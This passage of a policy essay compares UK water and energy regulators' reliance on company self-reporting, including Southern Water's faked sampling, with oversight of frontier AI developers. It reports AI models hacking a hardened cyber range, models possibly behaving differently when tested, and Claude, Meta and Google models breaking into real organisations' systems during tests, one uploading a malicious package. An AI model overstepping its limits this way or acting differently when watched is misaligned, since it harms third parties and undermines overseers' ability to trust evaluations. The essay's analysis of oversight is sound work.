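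Water mains are the clearest case of neglect. David Black, then Ofwat's chief executive, told the Public Accounts Committee that mains last about 120 years, so the average replacement rate since privatisation, 0.83 per cent a year, seemed roughly right. For 2020 to 2025 Ofwat funded about half that rate, 0.4 per cent, which the companies had forecast in their own plans. At 0.4 per cent a year, renewing the network would take 250 years. The companies then replaced only about 0.14 per cent a year, about a third of what Ofwat had funded. At that rate, the National Audit Office calculated, renewal would take 700 years.

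Ofwat did not take the money back. Black said a 2011 review had told the regulator to stay out of the details of companies' business and judge them on results, such as the number of burst mains. Companies could choose how to achieve those results, but they had not taken the responsibility that the review expected. For 2025 to 2030, Ofwat is funding more replacement and will return the money to customers if companies don't do the work.

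Ofwat still denies that it allowed the water companies too little money. It says that spending on long-term maintenance has risen by 3 per cent a year above inflation since privatisation, and that its 2019 allowance for running and maintaining networks was only 0.4 per cent below what companies requested. Almost all of them then overspent. Anglian estimated the overspending at £8.6 billion, and Thames Water cited that estimate to the competition authority as evidence that the allowances had been too low. Ofwat attributes the overspending largely to energy prices, the pandemic and other shocks that the companies had not forecast either.

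Ofwat also says that the condition of water mains has held steady or improved since 2009. This is its weakest argument, because it grades mains by how often they burst. A company can prevent bursts by lowering the water pressure, so a main can keep its grade while it ages. Ofwat accepts that steady grades alongside so little replacement may mean that companies are relying on short-term fixes. For about 30 per cent of assets by value, including treatment works, it could not get comparable condition data for the 2024 review. The economic theory assumes that the company knows its true costs, but the companies also had less information about these assets and were partly guessing, as Ofwat was.

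The first proper check came in August 2026, with Ofwat's *PR24 cost change process* (2026). Companies inspected and photographed a representative sample of six kinds of asset, and the consultancy Baringa compared the results. Thirty-seven per cent of boreholes and 29 per cent of trickle filters, which treat sewage, scored worse than "adequate". Ofwat found a clear industry-wide problem with both and some sign of one with three other kinds of asset. But only 8 per cent of rapid gravity filters, which clean drinking water, scored worse than adequate, although companies had said these needed much more spending.

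So the companies were right about boreholes and, judging by their visible condition, apparently wrong about gravity filters. Eighteen years of comparing past spending could not have shown which claim was right. When Ofwat decided how much extra to allow, it also gave the companies' evidence more weight than its benchmarks, much as the commission had proposed.

### The penalty on Thames Water's plan

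Thames Water, which serves London, was £16.8 billion in debt and had the worst asset health in the industry by Ofwat's own measures. Its plan for 2025 to 2030 asked for more money for maintenance. Ofwat rated the plan "inadequate", citing a lack of evidence for the request, and cut the return the company could earn by 0.3 percentage points. The Independent Water Commission put the penalty at £141 million, a figure from Ofwat's July 2024 draft decision.

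The penalty came from a scheme that rewards companies for submitting plans close to Ofwat's view of their costs and penalises those that do not. In the worked example, Ofwat would penalise a company for claiming costs of £100 million when it thought they were £80 million. That deters exaggeration, but it also takes money from the companies that need it most, those whose pipes are so bad that they really do need £100 million. The commission warned of an "invisible gap", because companies may have stopped asking for money for maintenance they needed. If they did, the fact that Ofwat gave them nearly everything they asked for in 2019 is weak evidence that they got what they needed.

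Ofwat's treatment of Thames was more reasonable than it sounds. The draft penalty applied only if the company failed to improve its plan, according to the London Assembly's *Assembly Environment Committee responds to Ofwat consultation* (2024). The final decision still rated the plan inadequate, according to *Ofwat’s final determination on Thames Water* by Thames21, a London river charity. CCW, which represents customers, called the plan inadequate in a number of areas and the penalty justified in its *PR24 Draft Determination response Thames Water* (2024). Thames can also earn the money back at the next review. Ofwat had reason to doubt the company's word, because an earlier Ofwat investigation had found that the board's assurances about leakage were not based on solid information.

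Thames Water's *Asset Health Improvement Strategy* attributes the company's habit of repairing assets instead of replacing them to past levels of investment. The company's pipes may have been as bad as it feared, and its evidence may also have been as poor as Ofwat judged. The appeals did not settle the matter, because the competition authority's decisions of March 2026 do not apply to Thames (CMA, *PR24 Final determinations summary*, 2026).

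Ofwat had already used an alternative to paying in full or refusing, which is to release money in stages. Its *Consolidated PR19 final determinations* (2023) provides up to £300 million for London's water network, to be released as Thames delivers agreed work. If the company has exaggerated, customers lose less than they would with a single large allowance. But the regulator needs people who can judge whether each stage is complete.

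### Ofgem's generous networks and fragile suppliers

Ofgem made the opposite mistake with the energy networks. In 2013 it began setting their price controls for eight years instead of five, to encourage long-term planning. It set the cost allowances too high and could do little to correct them midway, so the companies earned more than expected. The National Audit Office estimated the cost to customers at £800 million, according to the Independent Water Commission. Ofgem has since gone back to five years. These controls included a form of menu, but Ofgem still overpaid. A menu built around costs of £100 million and £120 million will overpay every company if the true costs are £80 million and £100 million.

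Ofgem asked energy suppliers too few questions. For years it licensed new suppliers without adequately checking whether they could survive a jump in wholesale prices. Some had little capital of their own, sold energy at fixed prices without buying enough of it in advance, and financed themselves partly with customers' credit balances. Their owners would profit if wholesale prices stayed low, but other people would bear much of the loss if prices rose.

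Wholesale gas prices soared in 2021, and the price cap stopped suppliers from passing on the increase quickly. Nearly 30 suppliers failed within a year. In *The energy supplier market* (2022), the National Audit Office estimated that the failures cost customers about £2.7 billion, or £94 a household, and criticised Ofgem for letting so many suppliers operate with weak finances. Ofgem had tightened its checks on new entrants in 2019, but many weak suppliers already held licences. Ofgem could have insisted on seeing suppliers' capital and advance energy purchases, which are recorded in their books, unlike the condition of a buried pipe.

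### What AI testers get to see

AI testers have one large advantage over Ofwat. As Black told MPs, the only direct way to check a water main is to dig it up. Testers can give a model the same task hundreds of times and see how it performs, so they do not have to rely on the developer's claims about its abilities.

AI testers can test only what the developer gives them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Under voluntary arrangements like these, the developer decides which version to hand over, how long before release to do so, and how much to reveal about the model's training.

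Testers who get only the finished product can find out whether its safeguards stop them, but not always what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. To find that out, they need a version with the safeguards turned off. Reading the reasoning a model generated also helps testers understand why it did something, but developers often hide this reasoning from customers or show them only a summary.

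OpenAI described a productive arrangement with government testers in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British testers looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using prototypes and internal information unavailable to the public. Both teams probably learned more than an inspector with a legal warrant but no help from the engineers would have.

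However, developers can attach conditions to the access they give. METR, a non-profit that tests models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and received some of the model's reasoning and background information about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report. Ofwat does not need Thames Water's approval to publish a finding about the company. Someone outside a good working relationship can also interrupt it, as happened in the autumn of 2026, when the British institute went 17 days without new American models.

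### What an independent test can find

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. This one imitated a company's network, and the institute had hardened it and left no deliberate way in.

Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

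The institute built the network, ran the attacks and counted the results itself, so it did not have to rely on anyone else's reports. It can also run the same test on models from different developers, a comparison that no single company can easily match. Ofwat tries to compare companies through its benchmarks, but it infers their performance from figures they supply instead of measuring it directly.

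The institute tested the models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The results therefore show that the models can break into a hardened network under favourable conditions, but not how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a company that is defending its network. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

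OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported the rating. So in this case the developer had not played down the danger. But the result is little evidence about risks the institute did not test, or about developers that give it less access.

Test results also go out of date much faster than a survey of pipes. A borehole will be in much the same condition eight months after it is inspected. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two models could beat the institute's hardest network every time. An AI institute that stops testing for eight months may therefore know very little about the models in use by then.

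Keeping up takes skilled people. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, an unusually large number for such a government body. The European Commission planned an AI Office of about 140, but that included lawyers, policy specialists and administrators. The Drinking Water Inspectorate has 58 staff, and the Independent Water Commission heard that civil service pay limits make it hard to hire more specialists. The inspectorate can rely on standard laboratory tests, but there is no equally settled test of whether a model is safe, so AI bodies need people who can invent tests as well as run them.

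### Models used only inside companies

Developers use new models themselves before they sell them, especially to write code and do research, and they may keep some private for a long time. A model can cause harm at this stage if it gets into outside systems, if someone steals it, or if staff rely on flawed work it did on the next model. Testing before release comes too late for these risks, and outsiders may never test a model that the company doesn't release.

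The institutes learn about unreleased models only if developers choose to tell them, so they may know a lot about the models on sale and almost nothing about the most advanced ones.

California has gone furthest in closing this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They at least show the state that someone has considered the risk, but the company makes the assessment and writes the summary, and the state has no team of testers to check it. Ofwat's experience with business plans suggests that such summaries are most useful to readers who already know enough to challenge them.

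### What the EU AI Office can compel

The EU AI Office does not have to rely on goodwill. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, of which the office is part, can:

- demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model
- evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU
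- require access for that purpose through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code
- order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model

It can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of using, or learning that it will use, enough computing power to train a model that the law presumes it poses systemic risk. So the office may hear about a large model before the public does.

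Even with these powers, a developer can put a model on the European market without getting a licence or waiting for the office to test it. The act also applies mainly to models on the market. It largely excludes a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is hardly any record of how it uses them. Ofwat's record suggests that the power to demand information will be of little use unless the regulator can work out what is missing. Ofwat could require companies to send it almost anything about their regulated business, and it received tens of thousands of pages without learning the condition of the treatment works.

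Regulators lacked information partly because the companies lacked it too, and AI developers are in a similar position. They know far more than any regulator about how they trained a model, but they cannot tell from the code what it can do. They have to test it, and users sometimes find abilities that the developer missed. The office can demand documents to uncover what a developer is hiding, but it will have to run its own tests to find what the developer has overlooked.

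### Overstated costs and understated danger

Water companies gain by overstating their costs, because a higher estimate can bring a higher allowance. AI developers have more reason to understate danger, because a worrying test result can delay a release, put off customers or attract new laws. Neither tendency always holds. Some water companies have understated their pollution, and a developer may want to advertise how powerful its model is. OpenAI's "Critical" rating was a warning, but it was also a sign to customers that they were buying a powerful model.

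Because of this difference, a sceptical regulator should doubt different claims in the two industries. It suspects that a water company asking for £100 million needs less, but it should suspect that an AI developer reporting a harmless model has not looked hard enough. A regulator that discounted every alarming statement from an AI developer, as Ofwat learned to do with water companies' statements about maintenance, would be correcting in the wrong direction.

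Something like a menu might help here too, with an AI regulator offering developers a quick decision in return for deep access, or a slower one with less access. A developer that expects testers to find nothing would choose deep access, so the regulator could learn something from a refusal. But some developers would refuse for other reasons, such as fear of leaking commercial secrets, and the menu would not catch a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe.

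Uncertainty also has different effects in the two cases. If Ofwat cannot tell whether a water company needs more money, the company doesn't get it, so it has a strong reason to produce better evidence. An AI developer can release a model even if an AI institute cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. Unless someone has the power to delay the release, the developer loses nothing by telling the institute less.

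## What happens when companies supply the evidence on their own conduct?

Under operator self-monitoring, which began in 2009, a sewage works in England passes or fails mainly on samples that its owner takes. The system covers the treated water that leaves a works day and night, but not storm overflows.

Frontier AI laws similarly rely on developers to test their own models, describe the results and report their own accidents. Water companies have monitored themselves for 17 years, so there is a good record of what goes wrong.

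### How a sewage works passes its tests

Under the rules in the Environment Agency's *Water companies* (2018), a year of self-monitoring went roughly like this:

1. Before the year began, the company scheduled the days on which it would sample each works. The normal number was 12 or 24 a year, but a works that had met its limits for 12 months could drop to fewer, in some cases four.
2. The company hid the schedule from the staff who ran the works, so that they could not prepare.
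3. A sampler arrived and took one sample of the outflow. A works with 24 samples a year needed only two outside the hours of 9am to 3pm on weekdays.
4. An accredited laboratory, which could be the company's own, tested the sample for the pollutants that the permit limited.
5. The company reported every result at least quarterly, and any result over the limit normally within one working day.
6. The Environment Agency counted the results over the limit and decided whether the works had failed. It also audited the company's procedures.

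The rules allow a works two bad samples in 12, or three in 24, because even a well-run works has bad days. But with so few samples, a badly run works can pass too. Suppose a works breaks its limit on one day in five. If the company takes 12 samples on random days, the works has about a 56 per cent chance of passing. With 24 samples, the chance is about 26 per cent.

Small works sometimes have no outflow when the sampler arrives. When this happened, the sampler recorded the lack of flow, for example with a dated photograph, and the result counted as a pass, with no need for anyone to return another day. A company could therefore pass with an empty outlet, which was much easier to arrange than a clean sample.

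### Why the Environment Agency handed over the sampling

There are reasonable arguments for self-monitoring. Three years before the change, Wiggins (2006), in *MCERTS and the Water Industry*, said its main benefits were more continuous monitoring and more and better data. The government still defended it in Defra's *Coverage of Operator Self Monitoring* (2023), arguing that polluters should pay for monitoring and that the waste and chemical industries had monitored themselves for years.

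Companies also have people at their works every day, which no inspectorate could afford. Self-monitoring can make prosecution easier, because a company that reports its own breach has supplied evidence against itself. If it falsifies the report, it risks a more serious charge. That risk deters companies only if somebody is likely to notice the falsification, so the regulator needs enough money to check.

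Government grants for the Environment Agency's environmental protection work fell by more than half in the decade to 2020. In *Water quality in rivers* (2022), MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee called the monitoring of English rivers outdated, underfunded and inadequate. The agency made fewer visits and took fewer samples of its own, so it depended more on what the companies sent it.

Defra disputed this, saying the Environment Agency had increased its scrutiny of sewage works in 2019, when it replaced old inspection guidance with a mix of audits, data analysis and inspections. But an audit of procedures mostly shows whether a company has the right procedures, and much of the data the agency analysed came from the companies. The agency began taking its own samples to check theirs only in 2026, according to its *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*.

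### How Southern Water arranged for empty outlets

Southern Water treats sewage at 365 works in south-east England, about 300 of which have numerical limits in their permits. Between 2010 and 2017, some of its staff found out when samples were due to be taken and made sure there was nothing to sample.

Ofwat (2019) described the methods in its decision to penalise the company. Lists of upcoming sample dates circulated among people who should not have seen them. If a works was at risk of failing an upcoming sample, staff could send wastewater by tanker to another works, or pump the treated water back through the same works so that none reached the outlet. The sampler then found no flow, and the works passed. Some employees said senior managers had pressured them to do this.

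Southern later reviewed all 584 of its no-flow events from those years, using a method that outside consultants checked. It judged that 99 were very probably artificial and another 71 probably so, together 29 per cent of the no-flow events. These 170 suspect events were a tiny share of all Southern's samples, fewer than one in 50 even if each of the 300 works had been sampled only four times a year. An inspector who rechecked samples at random would probably have missed the scheme, while one who looked only at no-flow events would have found a suspect case every three or four checks.

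A few faked results could make a large difference because each works was allowed some bad samples. A works sampled 12 times a year fails on its third bad sample, so staff could turn that failure into a pass by getting rid of one. For 2013-14 Southern reported that five of its 298 works had failed, but the corrected figure was as high as 12. For 2015-16 it reported two failures instead of six. Ofwat (2019) noted in its earlier penalty notice that Southern had boasted at the time that its compliance was the best in its history.

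The false results also saved Southern money, because Ofwat's price reviews penalised companies whose works failed too often. Ofwat calculated that Southern had avoided £75 million in these penalties.

### How the scheme came to light

The sampling system did not catch Southern. Part of the evidence against the company came from shellfish sampled at Whitstable in November 2014, which contained high levels of *E. coli*, a sign of sewage. Environment Agency officers checked the diary of a nearby Southern site and found that it had released untreated sewage for 20 hours the day before (Johnson, 2021, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson*). Southern had not reported the release.

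A month earlier, an officer at Southern's Eastchurch works, on the Isle of Sheppey, had watched untreated sewage run from full storm tanks into a creek. Southern had consistently reported no spills at Eastchurch, but there were 257 over six years.

When the agency tried to investigate, it met obstruction that it called unprecedented for a company of that size. Employees refused to hand over documents or answer questions. They admitted they were breaking the law, but said managers or the company's solicitor had told them to refuse. Three employees were convicted of obstruction, but the company was acquitted.

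The agency told Ofwat in December 2016 that it was looking into Southern's compliance data. In June 2017 Ofwat used its legal powers to demand documents. That November, while collecting emails for its answer, Southern found messages about the sampling. Southern's investigators then searched about three million emails and attachments for terms such as "no flow" and "next sample".

Reuters' *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (2026) reports Southern's claim that an internal investigation uncovered the failures and that the company reported them to regulators as soon as it identified them. Southern's account omits why it was reading the emails. Ofwat says Southern also waited until March 2018 to tell it about an investigation that had begun the previous November.

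Neither regulator knew about the faked samples when it started asking questions. The agency had physical evidence of pollution that did not fit the company's reports, and Ofwat had the power to demand internal documents. If auditors had only asked Southern whether it kept its sampling schedule secret, the company would probably have said yes.

### What Southern paid

Ofwat announced a settlement worth about £126 million in 2019, but most of it was money that Southern would have owed anyway.

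| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price review penalties Southern had avoided, adjusted for the delay | £91.2m |
| Further rebates to customers in place of a larger penalty | £31.7m |
| Penalty paid to the Treasury | £3m |

So misleading the regulator and running the works badly cost Southern just under £35 million extra. Ofwat put the penalty at £37.7 million because it valued the early repayment of customers at another £3 million. The penalty was 6.7 per cent of the turnover of Southern's wastewater business, against a legal maximum of 10 per cent.

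The better-known £90 million criminal fine of July 2021 was for discharging untreated sewage into coastal waters, not for the faked samples. Southern pleaded guilty to 51 offences committed between 2010 and 2015. The 6,971 discharges, at 17 sites, lasted more than 61,000 hours in total.

The judge, Johnson, set £6 million for each of the 16 treatment works and £3 million for the remaining site, added £36 million for what Southern had gained, and then took a third off for the guilty pleas. The under-reporting of spills and the obstruction of the agency increased the fine.

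At the Eastchurch sewage works, someone had fixed a board across the inlet years earlier, so the works could take in only about half the sewage it was supposed to treat. The rest went into storm tanks, which sometimes overflowed. Staff knew, and a manager who repeatedly asked for repairs was refused. The manager said "end of pipe compliance" had "always been king", meaning that the company concentrated on the quality of the treated water because that was what earned it money. Sewage that never went through treatment did not affect the score, and when the treated water was likely to fail as well, staff could make sure the outlet was empty.

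Southern's reporting remained unreliable after that. On 17 July 2026 the same judge sentenced it for 13 more offences, including failures to notify the Environment Agency (Johnson (2026), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson*). The pollution took place between 2019 and 2021, some of it around the time of the Ofwat settlement. The Environment Agency said Southern had delayed reporting the pollution.

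Five days later the agency announced charges over the sampling itself. It alleges that four former employees, including the chief executive Matthew Wright, conspired to defraud the agency and Ofwat between 2012 and 2017, and helped Southern avoid at least £45 million in penalties. The High Court rejected Wright's argument that the agency had no power to bring such a charge (Popplewell (2026), in *Matthew Wright v Medway Magistrates' Court*). No court has yet tried the allegations. Southern faces separate charges of breaching its permits.

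It is unclear how common such practices were elsewhere. The Environment Agency has been investigating possible permit breaches by every water and sewerage company in England, at more than 2,000 works. In May 2024 it won a conviction against Anglian Water for failing to hand over records (Environment Agency, 2024). The conviction shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a company, but it does not show that Anglian faked anything.

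The rule that made the scheme possible stayed in force for about six years after Ofwat published an account of how Southern had abused it. In the year to July 2026, the agency began requiring companies to reschedule a sample if the sampler finds no flow.

### The assurances about prepayment meters

Energy suppliers misled their regulator in a different way. A supplier with a court warrant can enter the home of a customer in debt and fit a prepayment meter, which cuts off the supply when the credit runs out. Ofgem prohibited suppliers from doing this to people in very vulnerable situations, and the suppliers said they checked for such customers. In November 2022 Ofgem published a review of how suppliers treated vulnerable customers. It relied largely on information from the suppliers, and put British Gas in the group with only minor weaknesses.

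Ten weeks later, in February 2023, *The Times* published a report on forced meter installations. One of its reporters had taken a job with Arvato, a debt collection firm that worked for British Gas, and had accompanied agents as they forced their way into customers' homes, including that of a single father with three young children. Ofgem asked all suppliers to stop forced installations, and a senior judge told magistrates to stop approving warrants for them. Suppliers had fitted about 94,000 meters by force in 2022.

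The courts had also relied on suppliers' word. To get a warrant, a supplier swore that it had made the proper checks, and magistrates approved applications in bulk. The *i* newspaper reported that one court had approved 496 in under four minutes.

British Gas said it had not known how Arvato's agents behaved. If so, its assurances were sincere but worthless, because it was repeating what a contractor had told it. Southern's managers could have found the truth in their own emails, but British Gas would have had to send someone out with the agents. In May 2025 Ofgem announced that eight other suppliers would together pay compensation or write off debts worth £18.6 million, so the problem went well beyond one contractor.

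### Cleaner air on the days that counted

Stopping companies from taking their own measurements would not be enough if everyone still knew when the measurements were due. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) studied American air quality monitors run by state and local governments rather than by polluters. The monitors operated only one day in six, on a calendar that the federal government published in advance.

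Zou estimated pollution on the days when the monitors were off by using satellites, which record how hazy the air is every day. The air was about 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so it can't easily explain the gap. The gap was wider when pollution was high and an area was more likely to break the federal standard.

The effect is small, and factories may not have caused all of it. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments were helping to lower the readings. They had a reason to, because breaking the standard brings costly restrictions. So even a public body can game a test if a bad result would hurt it.

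### What might replace self-monitoring

The water companies now want to end self-monitoring. Their trade body, Water UK, says in *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring* that the public have no faith in it and that it "must be scrapped". Water UK says it has held this view for several years. Water Briefing (2026) reported the call in April.

An industry can have reason to ask for tougher monitoring, because a company with clean outflows gains little from reporting them if nobody believes the figures. Southern's conduct made every other company's good results look suspicious. Water UK also had less to lose by asking, since the political decision had already gone against it.

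The Independent Water Commission's *Roadmap to rebuild trust in water sector unveiled in major new report* proposed improving self-monitoring through automation, third-party assurance and inspections. The government went further and promised to replace self-monitoring with Open Monitoring, which does not yet exist and which Water UK describes as "not fully defined". One option, according to Envirotech Online's trade magazine article *UK* (2025), is automatic monitoring of treated water as it leaves the works, with independent accreditation. MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee also want the public to have full access to the data.

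Automatic monitors would deal with the problem Zou found, because there is no schedule to leak. But the continuous monitors that companies are to install in rivers, above and below their outlets, are not precise enough to test chemicals such as ammonia against permit limits, according to Water UK. They also miss many of the pollutants that permits cover, so someone will still have to take samples.

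Who looks after the instruments also matters. At Eastchurch, the permit required Southern to treat 219 litres of sewage a second before diverting any to the storm tanks, but the flow monitor was set to read no higher than 200. When Southern reviewed all its works, it found 182 problems with monitoring equipment and systems. A live public feed from a badly set meter would still have given the public wrong readings.

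In the meantime, the Environment Agency has tightened the old system. It has increased inspections, and its staff now accompany some of the companies' samplers. It also takes its own samples to check against the companies' results. This is probably the most useful change, provided the companies don't know which treatment works it will choose, because a mismatch between two samples from the same outlet is much harder to explain away than a gap in the paperwork.

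### What AI developers have to report

AI developers publish two main documents about safety. A system card describes one model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and is usually published with the model. A safety framework covers all of the developer's most capable models, and sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, but laws in California, New York and the EU now require something similar.

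| | Who gets the reports | Who verifies them | What a false statement risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system cards | The public | Nobody has to, though outside testers may check parts | Damage to reputation, and possibly a claim for misleading customers or investors |
| California's SB 53 | The public gets frameworks and model reports; the emergency services office gets incident reports | No official checks them routinely; the attorney general can investigate | A civil penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
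| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public gets frameworks and model reports; a new state office gets incident reports | The new office oversees developers, but the act requires no independent audit | A civil penalty, which the attorney general seeks in court |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | The AI Office, often with the help of outside evaluators | A fine from the European Commission |

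The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models before putting it on the market. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. That makes the code stricter than either American law. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

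Deadlines for incident reports vary. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and SB 53's definition leaves out most near misses. It covers the theft of a model or a loss of control over it only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

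SB 53's exception for good faith is reasonable, because the law should not punish honest mistakes about what a model can do. But it will make false statements hard to prove. A sewage permit sets a numerical limit that anyone can check a sample against, but there is no agreed measure of whether a developer has "adequately" managed the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon.

Published documents do let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it says it did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation without inside information because OpenAI had published both the framework and an account of what it did. It would have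 had no case if OpenAI had written a vaguer framework, and the law gives developers plenty of freedom to do that.

### The Claude break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into the computer systems of real organisations. Each began as a test of the model's hacking skills. The model's instructions described its environment as a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had given it a live internet connection. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where anyone could have downloaded it.

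In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic faulted the models as well as the setup. It concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by them to hide what they had done.

Anthropic published embarrassing information about its own products, which compares well with Southern Water's conduct. Southern told the Environment Agency there were no spills and told its staff not to talk to investigators. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to publish the information, since nobody was hurt and the models had not deceived their developer. The EU code is more likely to cover such cases, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

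People outside Anthropic can check some of the account. The organisations whose systems the models entered have their own logs, which should show when the models got in and how far they went. The operators of the software library should have a record of the malicious package and who downloaded it.

The rest of the evidence is in Anthropic's files. Only its transcripts, the full records of what the models wrote and did, can show whether the models really believed they were in a simulation and whether they tried to hide what they had done. Outsiders also can't tell from the four published cases how many other tests had the same fault. Anthropic may have found every incident, or only those that left obvious traces.

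An independent reviewer could narrow this down without taking Anthropic's list on trust. The reviewer would ask for a record of every hacking test in the period and check a random selection for connections to the outside world. They would also look closely at tests with missing or incomplete records, since all of Southern's fakery involved missing samples.

Other evidence suggests the problem extended beyond one company. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and *The Indian Express*. British government testers reported an incident involving a Claude model, in addition to Anthropic's four. A regulator that ranked developers by their number of reported incidents would reward any that hadn't looked for them.

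### How complete are the disclosures?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found large gaps in what AI developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about matters such as training data, risks and the effects of their models. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but the questions and the companies have changed since then, so the fall may overstate how much disclosure got worse.

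AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, come with even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Many of these agents run on another company's model that has its own system card, but that card may not cover what happens when the agent can use someone's email or bank account.

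Both audits took place before most of the new laws had any effect, so disclosure may have improved since. They also recorded only whether a company had published an answer, without checking that it was true. Southern would have done well on such a test in 2016, because it published its compliance figures every year, to a tenth of a percentage point.

### Who can speak up?

Many people at Southern knew something was wrong. A scientist at Eastchurch said everyone was well aware that the works did not take the flow its permit required, and that staff had reported it to "the business". The judge found it inconceivable that those at the top of the company had not known of the problems. The staff's warnings stayed inside the company, and nobody there acted on them.

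AI companies have also given their staff reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

SB 53 now bars developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities, or a manager who can deal with the problem, about a breach of the law or a serious danger to public safety from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors on the reports at least once a quarter. Such briefings would have been useful at Southern, because they make it much harder for directors to say later that they weren't told.

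However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. At Southern, the people with the best evidence included staff at the works and those who arranged the tankers. At an AI company, they might be contractors who label data or engineers who set up test environments. California's general whistleblower law protects some of them, but only if they have reason to believe that the company broke a law, and a developer can do something dangerous without breaking one.

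The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Those rules protect contractors and former staff as well as employees.

Britain's general whistleblower law, passed in 1998, gives the strongest protection to workers who go to their employer or to an official body on a government list. There is no frontier AI regulator to put on that list. An engineer in London who believed a system card was false could approach the AI Security Institute, but the institute has no power to demand the emails that would show whether the engineer was right.

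## Were the utility regulators captured, and could AI regulators be?

Jonson Cox ran Anglian Water before chairing Ofwat from 2012 to 2022. Cathryn Ross, Ofwat's chief executive from 2013 to 2017, later helped run Thames Water. Moves like these make many people suspect that Ofwat favoured the companies, although the companies complain that it was hostile and too keen on low bills.

The evidence suggests that Ofwat relied too heavily on what water companies told it and gave ministers too much of what they wanted. There is little evidence that the companies bought its favour. Bodies that oversee AI are probably more exposed to the first two problems than Ofwat was.

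### How an industry can steer its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation because governments can do things for companies that companies can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Stigler wrote that an industry acquires regulation that is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

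Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to set stricter limits where trucks competed with railways for short journeys, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks.

Voters put up with this because each of them has little at stake. Take again the water company with assets of £5 billion and two million customers. If Ofwat raises its allowed return by a tenth of a percentage point, investors gain £5 million a year and the average customer pays £2.50 a year more. The company could sensibly spend £1 million on economists and lawyers to argue for the increase, but hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to oppose it.

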